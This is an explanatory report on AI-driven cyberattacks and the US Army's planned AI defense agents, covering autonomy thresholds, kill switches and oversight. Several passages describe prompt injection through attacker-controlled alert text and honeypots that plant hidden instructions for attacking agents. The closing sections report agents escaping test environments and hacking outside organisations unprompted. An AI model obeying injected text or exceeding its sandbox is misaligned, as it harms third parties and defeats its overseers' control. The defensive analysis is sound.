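Some invented numbers illustrate how much the overlap matters. Suppose 3,000 intrusions begin on an army's networks at the same moment, 50 analysts are on duty, and each intrusion takes one analyst 20 minutes to examine and stop. That is 1,000 hours of work, which would take the 50 analysts 20 hours. After three hours, which is all Storm-0940 needed in some of its attacks, they would have stopped only 450 of the 3,000 intrusions.

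The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cases for analysts | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Every intrusion needs an analyst for 20 minutes | 3,000 | 20 hours |
| Ordinary measures stop 90% without an analyst | 300 | 2 hours |
| The same, and every ten remaining alerts belong to one case | 30 | 20 minutes |
| Nothing stops them, and one in ten takes three hours | 3,000 | 36 hours |

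Ordinary measures, such as up-to-date software and a second login step, stop an attempt before an analyst has to look at it. Together with grouping duplicates, they cut the work in this example from 20 hours to 20 minutes, without extra staff or AI. Doubling the number of analysts would only cut it to 10 hours.

A real attack would continue over time, so the rate of new cases matters most. Fifty analysts who need 20 minutes per case can clear 150 cases an hour. If new cases arrive more slowly than that, the team can keep up indefinitely, but if they arrive even slightly faster, the queue keeps growing. In these terms, the April scenario's claim that attacks outpace human defenders means that cases needing a person arrive faster than people can clear them. An attacker with AI can easily increase the arrival rate, whereas training another 50 analysts takes the defender months or years.

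The order in which analysts handle intrusions also matters. If only about one intrusion in twenty would do serious damage, as Vapor Panda's results suggest, then roughly 150 of the 3,000 are dangerous. The team could deal with those in an hour, but it doesn't know which they are. An attacker can exploit this by sending many crude attacks to keep analysts busy while a careful one proceeds. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically, which would remove at least some intrusions from the analysts' queue.

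### Do the attacks adapt?

Pugh told Breaking Defense that the adversary "continuously adapted to the Army's defensive posture". Adapting to a fixed obstacle is easier than adapting to an opponent who responds. A burglar who finds the front door locked can try a window, but breaking in is harder if a guard is moving around the house and changing the locks.

AI agents handle obstacles well. Martin reports that the NCSC credits the current frameworks with searching exhaustively and learning instantly from their failures. Faisal (2026), in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, similarly reports the FBI's finding that agents rework failed requests and use newly discovered login details on their own. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models went further by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on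 its ranges before.

There is much less evidence about opponents. The most relevant experiment, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups. The defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten settings. The two then worked against each other for about five and a half hours, while the defender watched for signs of intrusion, blocked addresses, locked accounts and isolated services.

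The researchers ran this 20 times, ten on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military one. They counted a network as compromised if the attacker gained control of the system that manages its accounts, or took over at least three machines by moving from one to the next. The attacker compromised the company network all ten times, and in eight of those runs it used the defender's own management software in the attack. On the military network it failed all ten times. It ran out of usable routes and kept repeating the same scans, unlike the adversary in the April exercise, which never ran out of new approaches.

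The split did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or which of two defender models it faced, so the layout of the network probably mattered most. Earlier work by members of the same team found that an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company-grade range completely and about 48 hours for a military-grade one. The sessions on the military network look short by comparison, but Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing because the attackers had got stuck well before the end.

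The experiment does not establish that military networks are safe. It covers only two networks, and Opus 4.6 is now an old model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and its successors solved it every time, so a stronger attacker might well have found a route that Opus 4.6 missed. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security models to governments, and one of the two defenders was the company's own product. Both sides were AI, so the results cannot show how a human team would have done, which is the subject of the Army's scenario.

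According to The Hacker News, people were still picking the targets and supervising the agents in the attacks known by early December. This slows attackers somewhat, although choosing a target takes much less time than breaking into it. Current attack frameworks are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, but the NCSC warns that future ones may emphasize stealth more.

### Thirty years of postponed maintenance

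The military network that resisted Opus 4.6 was a simulation, and its defender could start by putting it in order. The Pentagon's real networks are in worse shape, according to Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the department's cyber defense command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared communications. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, he said that the military had for three decades "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems" (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). Soldiers look after a tank because they know it is a weapon, but in Stanton's view they never came to see the network that way.

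Security teams cannot fix every vulnerability, so they rank them by severity and fix the critical ones first. Minor ones wait, sometimes for years, which used to be more defensible because an attacker could do little with any one of them. Stanton said that AI has undermined this approach because an attacker can now chain several seemingly insignificant flaws to serious effect. Thirty years of postponed maintenance has left many minor flaws that could be combined this way. He also said that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold, but gave no period or source.

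Repairs to a military network can cause harm. Stanton described an infantryman in contact with the enemy who depends on a radio run by software. If somebody changes a setting elsewhere on the network without understanding the consequences, the radio may stop working. He was warning about AI agents, but a hurried patch by a human administrator could have the same effect. An army therefore has good reason to test changes before making them, and to avoid some changes while troops are fighting. An attacker using an AI agent doesn't need to take these precautions.

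This helps explain Eubank's remark after the April exercise that telling somebody to "patch faster" is unrealistic. Other officials have continued to call for faster patching. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Stanton himself said in September that operators can no longer put off patches and upgrades.

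Stanton and Eubank disagree less than it seems, because they were talking about different problems. Stanton was talking about a backlog of overdue work, which an organisation with enough money and discipline can clear. Eubank was talking about a race between people installing patches and agents finding flaws, which people are likely to lose however disciplined they are. Clearing the backlog would still help in that race, because it would leave an attacker with fewer old flaws to combine with each new one. CISA suggests that organisations take systems they can't patch immediately off the network or protect them in some other way, though an army can't always remove a system that its units are using.

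### How much does basic security stop?

In its warning of 24 November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the tools gave attackers no capability they would not otherwise have had, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA agrees that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques or vulnerabilities that attackers use. Agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

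CISA recommends measures that were already familiar ten years ago. It advises organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly, require a second login step that fake websites cannot capture, and give each account only the permissions it needs. It also advises dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next, which is consistent with what Balassone and colleagues found about network layout. All these measures reduce the number of attacks that reach an analyst, the change that made the largest difference in the illustration above.

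The reassurance has two weaknesses. First, the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody has noticed. Noisy attacks on neglected systems are the easiest to notice and also the ones good practice stops best, so the true share of preventable attacks may be lower than the NCSC's experience suggests. Second, Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices and still fell in every completed run against the two newest models. Its defenses did have some effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through and the stronger models typically took between 15 and 43 hours. A security team on watch might have been able to stop them in that time.

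On 1 December, a week after its reassuring message, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are consistent because the first concerns what attackers were doing that autumn with free tools and mostly cheap models, while the second concerns what the best models can do with their safeguards off. If cheap models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, or a hostile state builds a comparable model, the November message will no longer hold. David Chismon, who co-wrote that message, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. According to Martin, Chismon's reason was that autonomous defenses were not yet mature enough to rely on.

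### Attacks on companies and attacks in a war

Good basic security protects a company partly because most attackers can move on to an easier target. An agent that tries 2,250 organisations needs only a few to be careless. But an adversary at war with the United States wants to disrupt particular networks at a particular time, so it would keep attacking a well-defended headquarters and spend far more per target than any criminal could justify.

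Such an adversary could also prepare by breaking in during peacetime and waiting, or by saving its best zero-days for the first day of fighting. AISI's setup mistake is informative because a model that starts with a foothold inside the network is in a similar position to an adversary who got in months earlier. Stealth would also matter less, because a spy has to stay hidden to keep spying, while an attacker who wants to confuse a headquarters for six hours may not care about being noticed.

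The defender also has fewer options in a war. A company that suspects an intrusion can take its systems offline for a day and lose some business, but a headquarters that disconnects during an operation may cause the disruption the enemy wanted. All of this makes defense in wartime harder than the recorded campaigns suggest. An army still has some advantages over a typical company, including staff on duty around the clock and the power to order its users to change how they work.

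According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change fundamentally what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Those gains alone may be enough to help a state preparing to invade a neighbour. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, argues that future systems that could run a whole cyberattack without people would make such attacks far more useful for military aims, including support for an invasion. It also warns that if both sides' systems act within minutes, their governments have less opportunity to stop a crisis from getting worse, largely regardless of how many analysts the defender has.

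## How would AI agents defend the Army's networks?

Analysts cannot examine every intrusion if attacks arrive in the numbers the Army imagined, so the Army wants AI agents to examine them and begin responding. After the April exercise, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, AFCEA reports. In Project Griffin, agents would respond to attacks. A second project would extend Panoptic Junction, an existing Army monitoring tool, to act on the threats it detects. The third would build "purple teams", agents that test the security of the Army's networks and suppliers. Together they make up Project ARDS (Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems).

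Griffin has the most detailed public design because the Army had to tell companies what to build. In August 2026, the Army asked for proposals for an Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which it described as a "core decision-making context filter", according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. IRON would sit between the tools that raise alerts and the tools that can block an intruder, and decide what action each alert calls for.

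### From an odd login to a blocked account

Suppose once more that a supply clerk's account logs in at night from an unfamiliar country and begins copying files. The login service records the time and place, the file server records which files were copied, and security software on the laptop records which programs are running. The Army already gathers large amounts of this data in Gabriel Nimbus, its main data platform for cyber defense. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told the U.S. Army that the difficulty was "making sense of the scale of data" quickly enough. Two newer tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, let soldiers ask questions about the data in ordinary English and turn the answers into briefings.

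People still have to read those briefings, whereas IRON would take in the alerts itself, in near real time, and try to tell genuine threats from false alarms. Many organisations already automate part of this with fixed rules, such as locking any account that logs in from abroad. That rule works instantly, but it also locks out every soldier who logs in while travelling abroad. An agent could instead look for the clerk's travel orders, check whether the laptop is the usual one, and see whether the same foreign address has tried other accounts. The language model makes this flexibility possible, but it can also make mistakes that a fixed rule would not, such as misreading a travel order or inventing one.

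If the agent concludes that the login is hostile, it has to choose a response. According to Lawrence, the Army wants IRON to have commands in seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. IRON should also be able to isolate a host, which means cutting one machine off from the network. Blocking the foreign address for an hour would be a mild response, and a clerk who really is travelling would lose an hour's work. Isolating the file server would stop the copying more reliably, but everyone else who uses the server would lose access to it.

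IRON would send these commands to security products that control the Army's machines, such as the management system Tychon or Microsoft's Defender antivirus tool, and those products would carry them out. Such products are called policy enforcement points, a term from network security, where engineers separate the component that decides whether to allow something from the component that enforces the decision. The Army can therefore use products it already has, and the agent can issue only commands that those products accept. But IRON can do little for a legacy machine that no such product controls, except perhaps block the traffic around it. According to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026), World Wide Technology, one of the two companies that won Griffin contracts, is working with a firm called Crogl on connections between agents and existing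 security tools.

Finally, IRON would open a service ticket for each action and update it as things change. Help desks use tickets to track problems, so when the clerk calls in the morning about a locked account, staff can see what happened. The Army wants this audit trail to be complete and automatic. The trail can show what the agent did, but it is a less reliable record of why, because a language model's written explanation of a choice does not always match how it made that choice.

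### How sure must the agent be?

The Army wants administrators to be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" that govern how strongly IRON may respond, because an agent will disconnect innocent users if it acts on weak evidence and will often act too late if it waits for proof.

A simple calculation shows why no single threshold would do. Let p be the probability that an intrusion is genuine, H the harm that isolating a machine would prevent if it is, and C the harm of isolating the machine by mistake. Isolating does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which works out as:

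p > C / (C + H)

For an office laptop, H might be 50 times C, so the agent should isolate the laptop at any probability above 1/51, or about 2%. For a server that a headquarters needs in the middle of an operation, a mistaken disconnection might do twice as much harm as the intrusion, which would raise the threshold to two thirds. The server's threshold might fall again once the operation is over. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but anyone who sets a threshold is making at least a rough judgement of how H compares with C.

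The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. If IRON assigns 70% confidence to each of 1,000 alerts, about 700 should be real attacks. Language models are often overconfident, so the Army would have to compare IRON's estimates with what investigators later find and correct for the difference. That takes time, because confirmed attacks on any one kind of system are rare.

The Army asked for two more controls to deal with mistakes. A "master kill switch" would stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response tiers within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands the agents had already triggered. If IRON isolated a server half a second after deciding to, the kill switch would not help, because the action would be over before an officer could reach it. For the switch to stop the most serious actions, the Army would have to delay them, which would give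 up some of the speed it wants from an agent.

Some commands are easier to undo than others. Lifting a firewall block takes moments, but removing a bad patch takes longer, and the infantryman in Stanton's example has no radio in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to begin with an action that is easy to reverse and investigate afterwards. The Army has already done this in tests of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield software platform with more than 40 applications. Monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while people investigated whether an attacker had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Axios does not report what the investigators found. The platform was then being tested and used in a staged battle in which soldiers fired blanks, and losing an application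 for an hour would do more harm in a real battle.

The Navy also expects to have to reverse an AI system's mistakes. Its call for a different AI system puts "dangerous hallucinations" in the same category of fault as a complete outage, and requires the supplier to guarantee a quick workaround or a return to an earlier version.

### Could an attacker turn the agents against the Army?

The Army wants IRON to follow a zero-trust design, which assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. A zero-trust network checks every request, wherever it comes from, while a traditional one largely trusts users once they have passed a check at its boundary. IRON is part of the network, so its requests have to be checked too. An agent that can isolate many of the Army's machines would be valuable to an intruder who gained control of it.

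In the *Synthetic APTs* experiment, the AI attacker often used the defender's own management software against it. IRON's enforcement points include similar software. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies in August that adding vulnerable agents could leave the Army worse off: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

An intruder may be able to mislead an agent without breaking into it. IRON would read security alerts, which can contain text chosen by the attacker, such as file names and the contents of web requests. A file name could include a sentence telling the agent to ignore this machine. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Developers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Restricting the agent to a fixed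 list of commands limits the damage it can do if misled. Storing the confidence thresholds where the agent cannot change them also helps.

An attacker could exploit even an agent that works as designed. By making a hundred healthy machines look infected, the attacker could get IRON to disconnect them all, which would shut down part of the Army's own headquarters. One safeguard would be to cap how many machines IRON can isolate in an hour without a person's approval. But a real attack on a hundred machines looks much the same at first, so the cap would slow the response to that too.

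Agents can also do harm with no attacker involved. By August, several leading AI companies had disclosed that agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Sok called the attack a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it, whereas an adversary would be trying to cause such effects.

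### The cost of having a model read everything

Companies usually charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Sok told companies in August that the Army would "have a problem" with a pilot that looked great and then led to inflated costs. He asked them how they would keep token use down.

Suppose that the Army's sensors produce 10 million events a day, and that an agent reads 2,000 tokens to judge each one at a price of $1 per million tokens. This would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year, compared with $2.6 million for the two Griffin contracts together. If ordinary software first discarded the 99% of events that look harmless, the cost would fall to $73,000 a year. The assumptions are made up, but they suggest that an affordable system would use a language model only on the events left after cheaper tools have filtered out most of them. Any attack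 that those tools discarded by mistake would never reach the agent. An attacker could also raise the cost by generating a lot of suspicious but harmless activity.

Army Cyber Command is building its own agents. It has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of token costs, Eubank said in August. He added that the military would never have enough computing power, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Smaller models are cheaper to run but generally reason less well, and a hostile state can use the best model it can get.

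### Panoptic Junction and its 87%

Assessments of Panoptic Junction began in April 2024, two years before the exercise, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom seeing successes with Panoptic Junction artificial intelligence capability* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* describes the tool's two stages. First, AI software reads the department's authorization records for its computer systems, along with intelligence about current threats, to identify the most important risks to a particular part of the network. A second set of AI functions then uses those priorities to search that part's event logs for anomalies or malicious activity. An office with old file servers would therefore get different monitoring from one that uses only cloud services.

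The designers particularly wanted to catch intruders who "live off the land" by using the administrative tools already on a network. Antivirus software has little to detect because these intruders bring no malware. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose presence in US critical infrastructure became public in 2023, is known for this technique.

Panoptic Junction depends on good records. If an office never recorded an old server, the first stage cannot include it when setting priorities. After three decades of postponed maintenance, some of the department's records are probably out of date.

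According to *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), the tool had an "87% success rate in detecting malicious activity" in its prototype phase. Roman, then Army Cyber Command's chief of public affairs, published the figure in July 2025 without saying how many attacks the testers used, what kind they were or how often the tool raised a false alarm. Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who led the command at the time, had said in November 2024 that anything the prototype missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behaviour that "could be categorized as benign". If Barrett and Roman meant the same tests, the two statements don't fit together well, because the testers should not have counted benign behaviour as missed malicious activity. Unsuccessful attacks do count as misses, and a defender would want to know about them because they show that someone is targeting the network.

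The tool's false-alarm rate matters more than its 87% detection rate, because malicious events are very rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and the tool catches 87 of those.

| Share of harmless events that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
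| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

All four rows have the same detection rate. In the second row, the tool correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events but still produces eleven or twelve false alarms for each real one. The false alarms are a nuisance if analysts only have to read them, but if the tool also isolated a machine after each one, it could disconnect up to a thousand healthy machines a day.

Pugh wants to take this step and asked in August how the Army could let Panoptic Junction "take action and actually do something". Barrett had listed fewer false alarms as one aim of a 12-month pilot with US Cyber Command. Eight months later, Roman wrote that the command was "now implementing" a 12-month pilot, so the work may have started late. The Army has not published a false-alarm rate from the pilot.

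### Purple teams

In cybersecurity, a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission and a blue team defends it. A purple team combines the two jobs, so the defenders learn about each successful attack immediately and can check whether their fix works. Skilled people are scarce, and most organisations can afford such tests only occasionally. AI agents could repeat the tests whenever the network changes.

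Pugh said the project uses agents to assess the security of "our current network and our vendors". Vendors matter because an intruder can reach a well-defended customer through a careless supplier. The Army's Project Gatekeeper also addresses this risk by using AI to examine suppliers' code in an isolated environment before the software joins the Army's network, according to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026).

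Army Cyber Command already had some relevant tools. One of them, GHOSTCREW, simulates attacks to predict which path an attacker might take and recommends actions to the human red team, which lets junior members benefit from their seniors' experience (Roman, 2025). By August 2026 the command also had agents in red-team roles, built by Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, as a soldier does. Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents practise in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage, and enter the Army's real network only over time.

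Eubank says an agent that makes a mistake is shown the right way and then "retrains itself". This could mean changing the underlying model or, with far less effort, adding a correction to the agent's written instructions. The difference matters for safety testing because a changed model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the correction, so the Army would have to test it again from the start.

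Purple-team agents would find flaws faster than the Army could fix them, at least at first. A list of unrepaired flaws would help defenders decide what to fix, but it would help an attacker just as much, so the Army would have to guard it closely. The project will improve security only if somebody has the time and authority to make the repairs, which is the organisational problem Eubank took away from the April exercise.

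### Decoys for AI attackers

The executives at the exercise discussed how to lure and manipulate hostile agents, and Pugh has since linked "agentic deception agents" to the work on Panoptic Junction. The basic idea is much older than AI. A defender sets up a honeypot, which is a fake server or account that legitimate users have no reason to access. Anyone who does access it is probably an intruder, so honeypots avoid most of the false alarms in the table above.

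AI attackers may be especially easy to catch with decoys. According to the NCSC, the frameworks in use in autumn 2026 search exhaustively, and an exhaustive search will eventually reach a decoy. A careful human intruder might suspect a trap if a server named "payroll backup" had the password "password".

Decoys can also show whether an intruder is an AI. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately weak servers on the internet and hid instructions in the servers' responses, such as a request to run a particular command. Ordinary attack programs ignore these instructions. A person might follow them but would need time to read and type, while a language model may follow them within a second or two. In three months the servers recorded more than eight million hacking attempts, and the researchers identified eight possible AI agents. AI attackers were evidently rare at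 the time, though there may have been more than eight because the method could miss any agent that ignored the hidden instructions.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs decoy services such as a file server that lets anybody in. When an attacking agent connects, Mantis sends it instructions that a person looking at the screen would not normally see. In its passive form, Mantis leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the agent's time and tokens. In its active form, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. The researchers reported that Mantis defeated the automated attacks more than 95% of the time.

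That figure describes 2024 models. Developers have since trained their models to resist injected instructions, and an attacker who knows about Mantis can tell an agent to distrust whatever it reads. The endless folders may remain more effective than the hidden instructions, because they can also trap an agent that is simply searching thoroughly. The active form raises a different problem for an army, because taking control of a machine in another country is hard to describe as defending one's own network.

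Wasting an attacker's money would achieve little against a state, since even doubling the $168 cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would add only a trivial sum. Wasting an attacker's time is more useful, because an intruder that spends three hours in a fake file system gives the defenders three hours to notice it. The Army will also have to keep its own agents away from the decoys. Army Cyber Command has 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the department's network every day, and each could set them off.

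### Tests of automated defense

The best-known controlled test of automated defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, each with a system built to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the average cost was about $152 per task.

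The result supports one of IRON's seven functions, patching vulnerabilities, and today's models would very likely do better. But the teams had the programs' source code, whereas the Army runs a lot of commercial software that only its makers can change. The organisers could also check automatically that a repaired program still worked, while no such check covers every radio and weapon that might depend on a military server.

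In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) studied a task closer to the rest of IRON's job. They trained a small model to read the logs of an intrusion and plan a recovery. At each step, the model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and chooses the one that should lead to the fastest recovery. This filters out some actions that sound sensible but would achieve nothing. The model's plans led to recovery up to 22% faster than those of much larger frontier models of the time, which is encouraging for the Army, which worries about token costs.

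The researchers used logs of past incidents, so no attacker was reacting to the plans. *Synthetic APTs* included an attacker that did react, and found that the outcome depended on the network, not on which model defended it. If the same is true of real networks, the Army may gain more from repairing and dividing up its old networks than from choosing the best model to run IRON.

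## How much may AI agents do without human approval?

Whichever model runs IRON, somebody has to decide when it may act without human approval. Eubank called this the biggest lesson his command took from the April exercise. In October 2026, Army Cyber Command still kept a human in the loop for all its agents' work, but Eubank and Pugh had both spoken of eventually giving agents more freedom. They have said much less about how the Army would decide when to do so.

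### The risk continuum

Pugh asked reporters, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" According to Breaking Defense, he said the Army might have "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime" during a conflict, when it is under repeated attack. Eubank told his staff that they probably needed to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like.

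Neither man described the scale's steps. Engineers often distinguish arrangements like the four below, which use the example of the supply clerk's account that logs in from abroad at night.

| Arrangement | What happens to the clerk's account |
|---|---|
| The agent advises | The agent reports the login, and an analyst decides what to do |
| Human in the loop | The agent drafts an order to lock the account and waits for approval |
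| Human on the loop | The agent locks the account while an analyst watches and can reverse it |
| Full autonomy | The agent locks the account, and nobody looks unless the clerk complains |

The Army could also mix these approaches, for example by letting an agent block a foreign address by itself but requiring human approval before it isolates a server. As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have published a written version of the continuum.

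The case for requiring less human approval is that review can take longer than the attack. Storm-0940 gained privileged access to some of its victims in under three hours, so a four-hour approval would have come too late there. Eubank told Axios and other outlets that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". Sok said in August that the Army was still responding "at the human speed", according to Lawrence.

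This timetable is much faster than the command's in July 2025, when Roman described a roadmap that began with AI assisting people and reached "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". The April scenario was set in 2027.

Speed alone is a weaker argument for letting agents act without approval than it sounds. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over the Zero Energy network, and an analyst can examine one alert in far less time. People become too slow mainly when alerts arrive in large numbers or when the person authorized to approve a response is asleep.

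### An illustration: the cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Some invented numbers help to answer Pugh's question. Suppose that an alert is real with probability p. If the agent acts at once and the alert is false, the Army loses D, because it has disconnected something healthy. If the agent waits for a person and the alert is real, the Army loses L, because the attacker carries on in the meantime. The other two outcomes cost nothing. Acting at once then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L, so acting at once is better when:

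p > D / (D + L)

This rule has the same form as the rule for isolating a machine, except that the alternative is to ask somebody first rather than to leave the machine connected.

| Situation | D | L | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| War makes delay more costly | 9 | 27 | 0.25 |
| War makes outages more costly too | 81 | 27 | 0.75 |

If an alert has a 60% chance of being real, acting at once in peacetime has an expected harm of 3.6 and waiting has an expected harm of 0.6, so the agent should wait. If war makes only delay more harmful, the expected harm of waiting rises to 16.2 and the agent should act. If war also makes an outage nine times as harmful, the expected harm of acting rises to 32.4, compared with 16.2 for waiting, so the agent should wait.

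War favors autonomy only if it multiplies the harm from delay by more than it multiplies the harm from an outage. In the last row, delay is 27 times as harmful as in peacetime and an outage nine times, so the threshold is somewhat below its peacetime level of 0.9. If an outage were also 27 times as harmful, the threshold would be 0.9 again, and if it were more harmful than that, agents would get less freedom in war than in peace.

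An outage in the network that handles soldiers' pay does about as much harm in war as in peace, but an outage in the system that passes orders to units under fire could get people killed. A single wartime setting for all the Army's networks would therefore be wrong for many of them, and a useful continuum would have to vary by system as well as by situation.

The Army can also lower L by approving actions faster. If an intruder does 3 units of damage an hour, a nine-hour wait for approval allows 27 units of damage, while a 20-minute wait allows 1. An on-duty officer with authority to approve actions could raise the threshold in the second row from 0.25 back to 0.9 without new software. Slow approval is the problem of "organizational speed" that Eubank described after the exercise, and fixing it would make some of the proposed autonomy unnecessary.

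It would not solve the volume problem. With 3,000 simultaneous intrusions and 50 analysts, the last alert in the queue waits about 20 hours, a loss of 60 units at 3 units an hour. With D at 9, the agent should act on that alert at any probability above about 0.13. These long waits are probably the main argument for letting agents act without approval.

The calculation counts every human review of an alert as correct, which overstates how reliable reviewers are. An analyst who has 20 seconds per alert and works with an agent that is usually correct will tend to approve whatever it proposes. Such approval adds delay and very little safety, so requiring it is only worthwhile if the analyst has time to check the agent's proposals and reject bad ones.

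### When does wartime begin?

If the agents' limits follow a continuum from peace to war, someone has to decide which of the two applies. An adversary that got into the network in peacetime can choose when to use its access. If officials loosen the limits only once they are sure a war has begun, the first attacks will probably come while peacetime rules still apply. Loosening them at the first sign of a crisis could leave the looser rules in place for months at a time.

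The adversary might also want the Army to loosen its rules on human approval. Tricking IRON into disconnecting healthy machines is most likely to work when the threshold is low, so an attacker could stage a wave of noisy, harmless attacks to get the Army to lower it.

Another problem is that agents would get the most freedom in the conditions they have practised least. The Army could reduce this problem by using the wartime settings on part of its network in peacetime, accepting a few needless outages to learn how the agents behave. According to Axios, Eubank conceded in April that the Army was also at a "very nascent stage" in working out how to defend its own AI.

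Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute raise a broader objection in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. They argue that agents are changing cyber operations faster than anyone is building the means to deploy them responsibly. They attribute this "control deficit" to weaknesses in the technology, a lack of trust between operators and agents, and insufficient governance. On this view, a continuum would be useful but would address only the governance problem.

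### What the Army allowed in 2026

In August, Eubank said humans were responsible for all the risk and the command had not "turned any agents loose". He and his staff met every day to set the agents' limits and ask whether a human or an agent should be responsible for each risk, DefenseScoop reports. He also said humans were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA. The phrase suggests some agents were already acting under supervision without waiting for approval of each step.

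By October the command had a more formal procedure. According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), people watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board inside Army Cyber Command then decides whether the agent may do that task unsupervised. Eubank said that for now all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

That phrase may suggest closer supervision than the agents had. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, and an agent can take a great many steps between checks. Daily checks are sensible for agents that search logs, where a mistake wastes time, but they would be too loose for agents that disconnect servers. The Army has not said publicly whether any agent on its live network may do that yet.

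Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Checking work is usually quicker than doing it, but even a reviewer ten times as fast as the officer would need about 18 days to check what the agent produced in two. The command will have to accept the delay, assign more reviewers, or check only a sample.

The command plans to relax the limits gradually. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," Eubank said in October, according to Lawrence. The command treats each agent like a new human operator and bases the agent's limits on what people have learned over the years about running, defending and attacking networks. The comparison is useful, but a good record is weaker evidence of future performance for an agent than for a soldier. A soldier who has handled fifty cases sensibly will probably handle a slightly unusual one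 well too, while a language model can do well on fifty and then fail on one that a person would find easy.

Eubank added that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That is good news, but the program was only about six months old, and its missions took place in peacetime, with people watching. The Army has not published how many missions the agents had completed. If they had completed 1,000 without straying, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, agents handling the 3,000 intrusions in the earlier illustration would stray about nine times.

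### Agents that attacked outside organisations

Eubank had reason to address the subject because AI companies had disclosed that agents had hacked outsiders during testing. In October The Intercept, an investigative news site, listed incidents involving computers of the Australian government, Hugging Face and the code-sharing platform RubyGems, as well as an attempted hack of the US Education Department. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), nobody had told the agents to attack anything.

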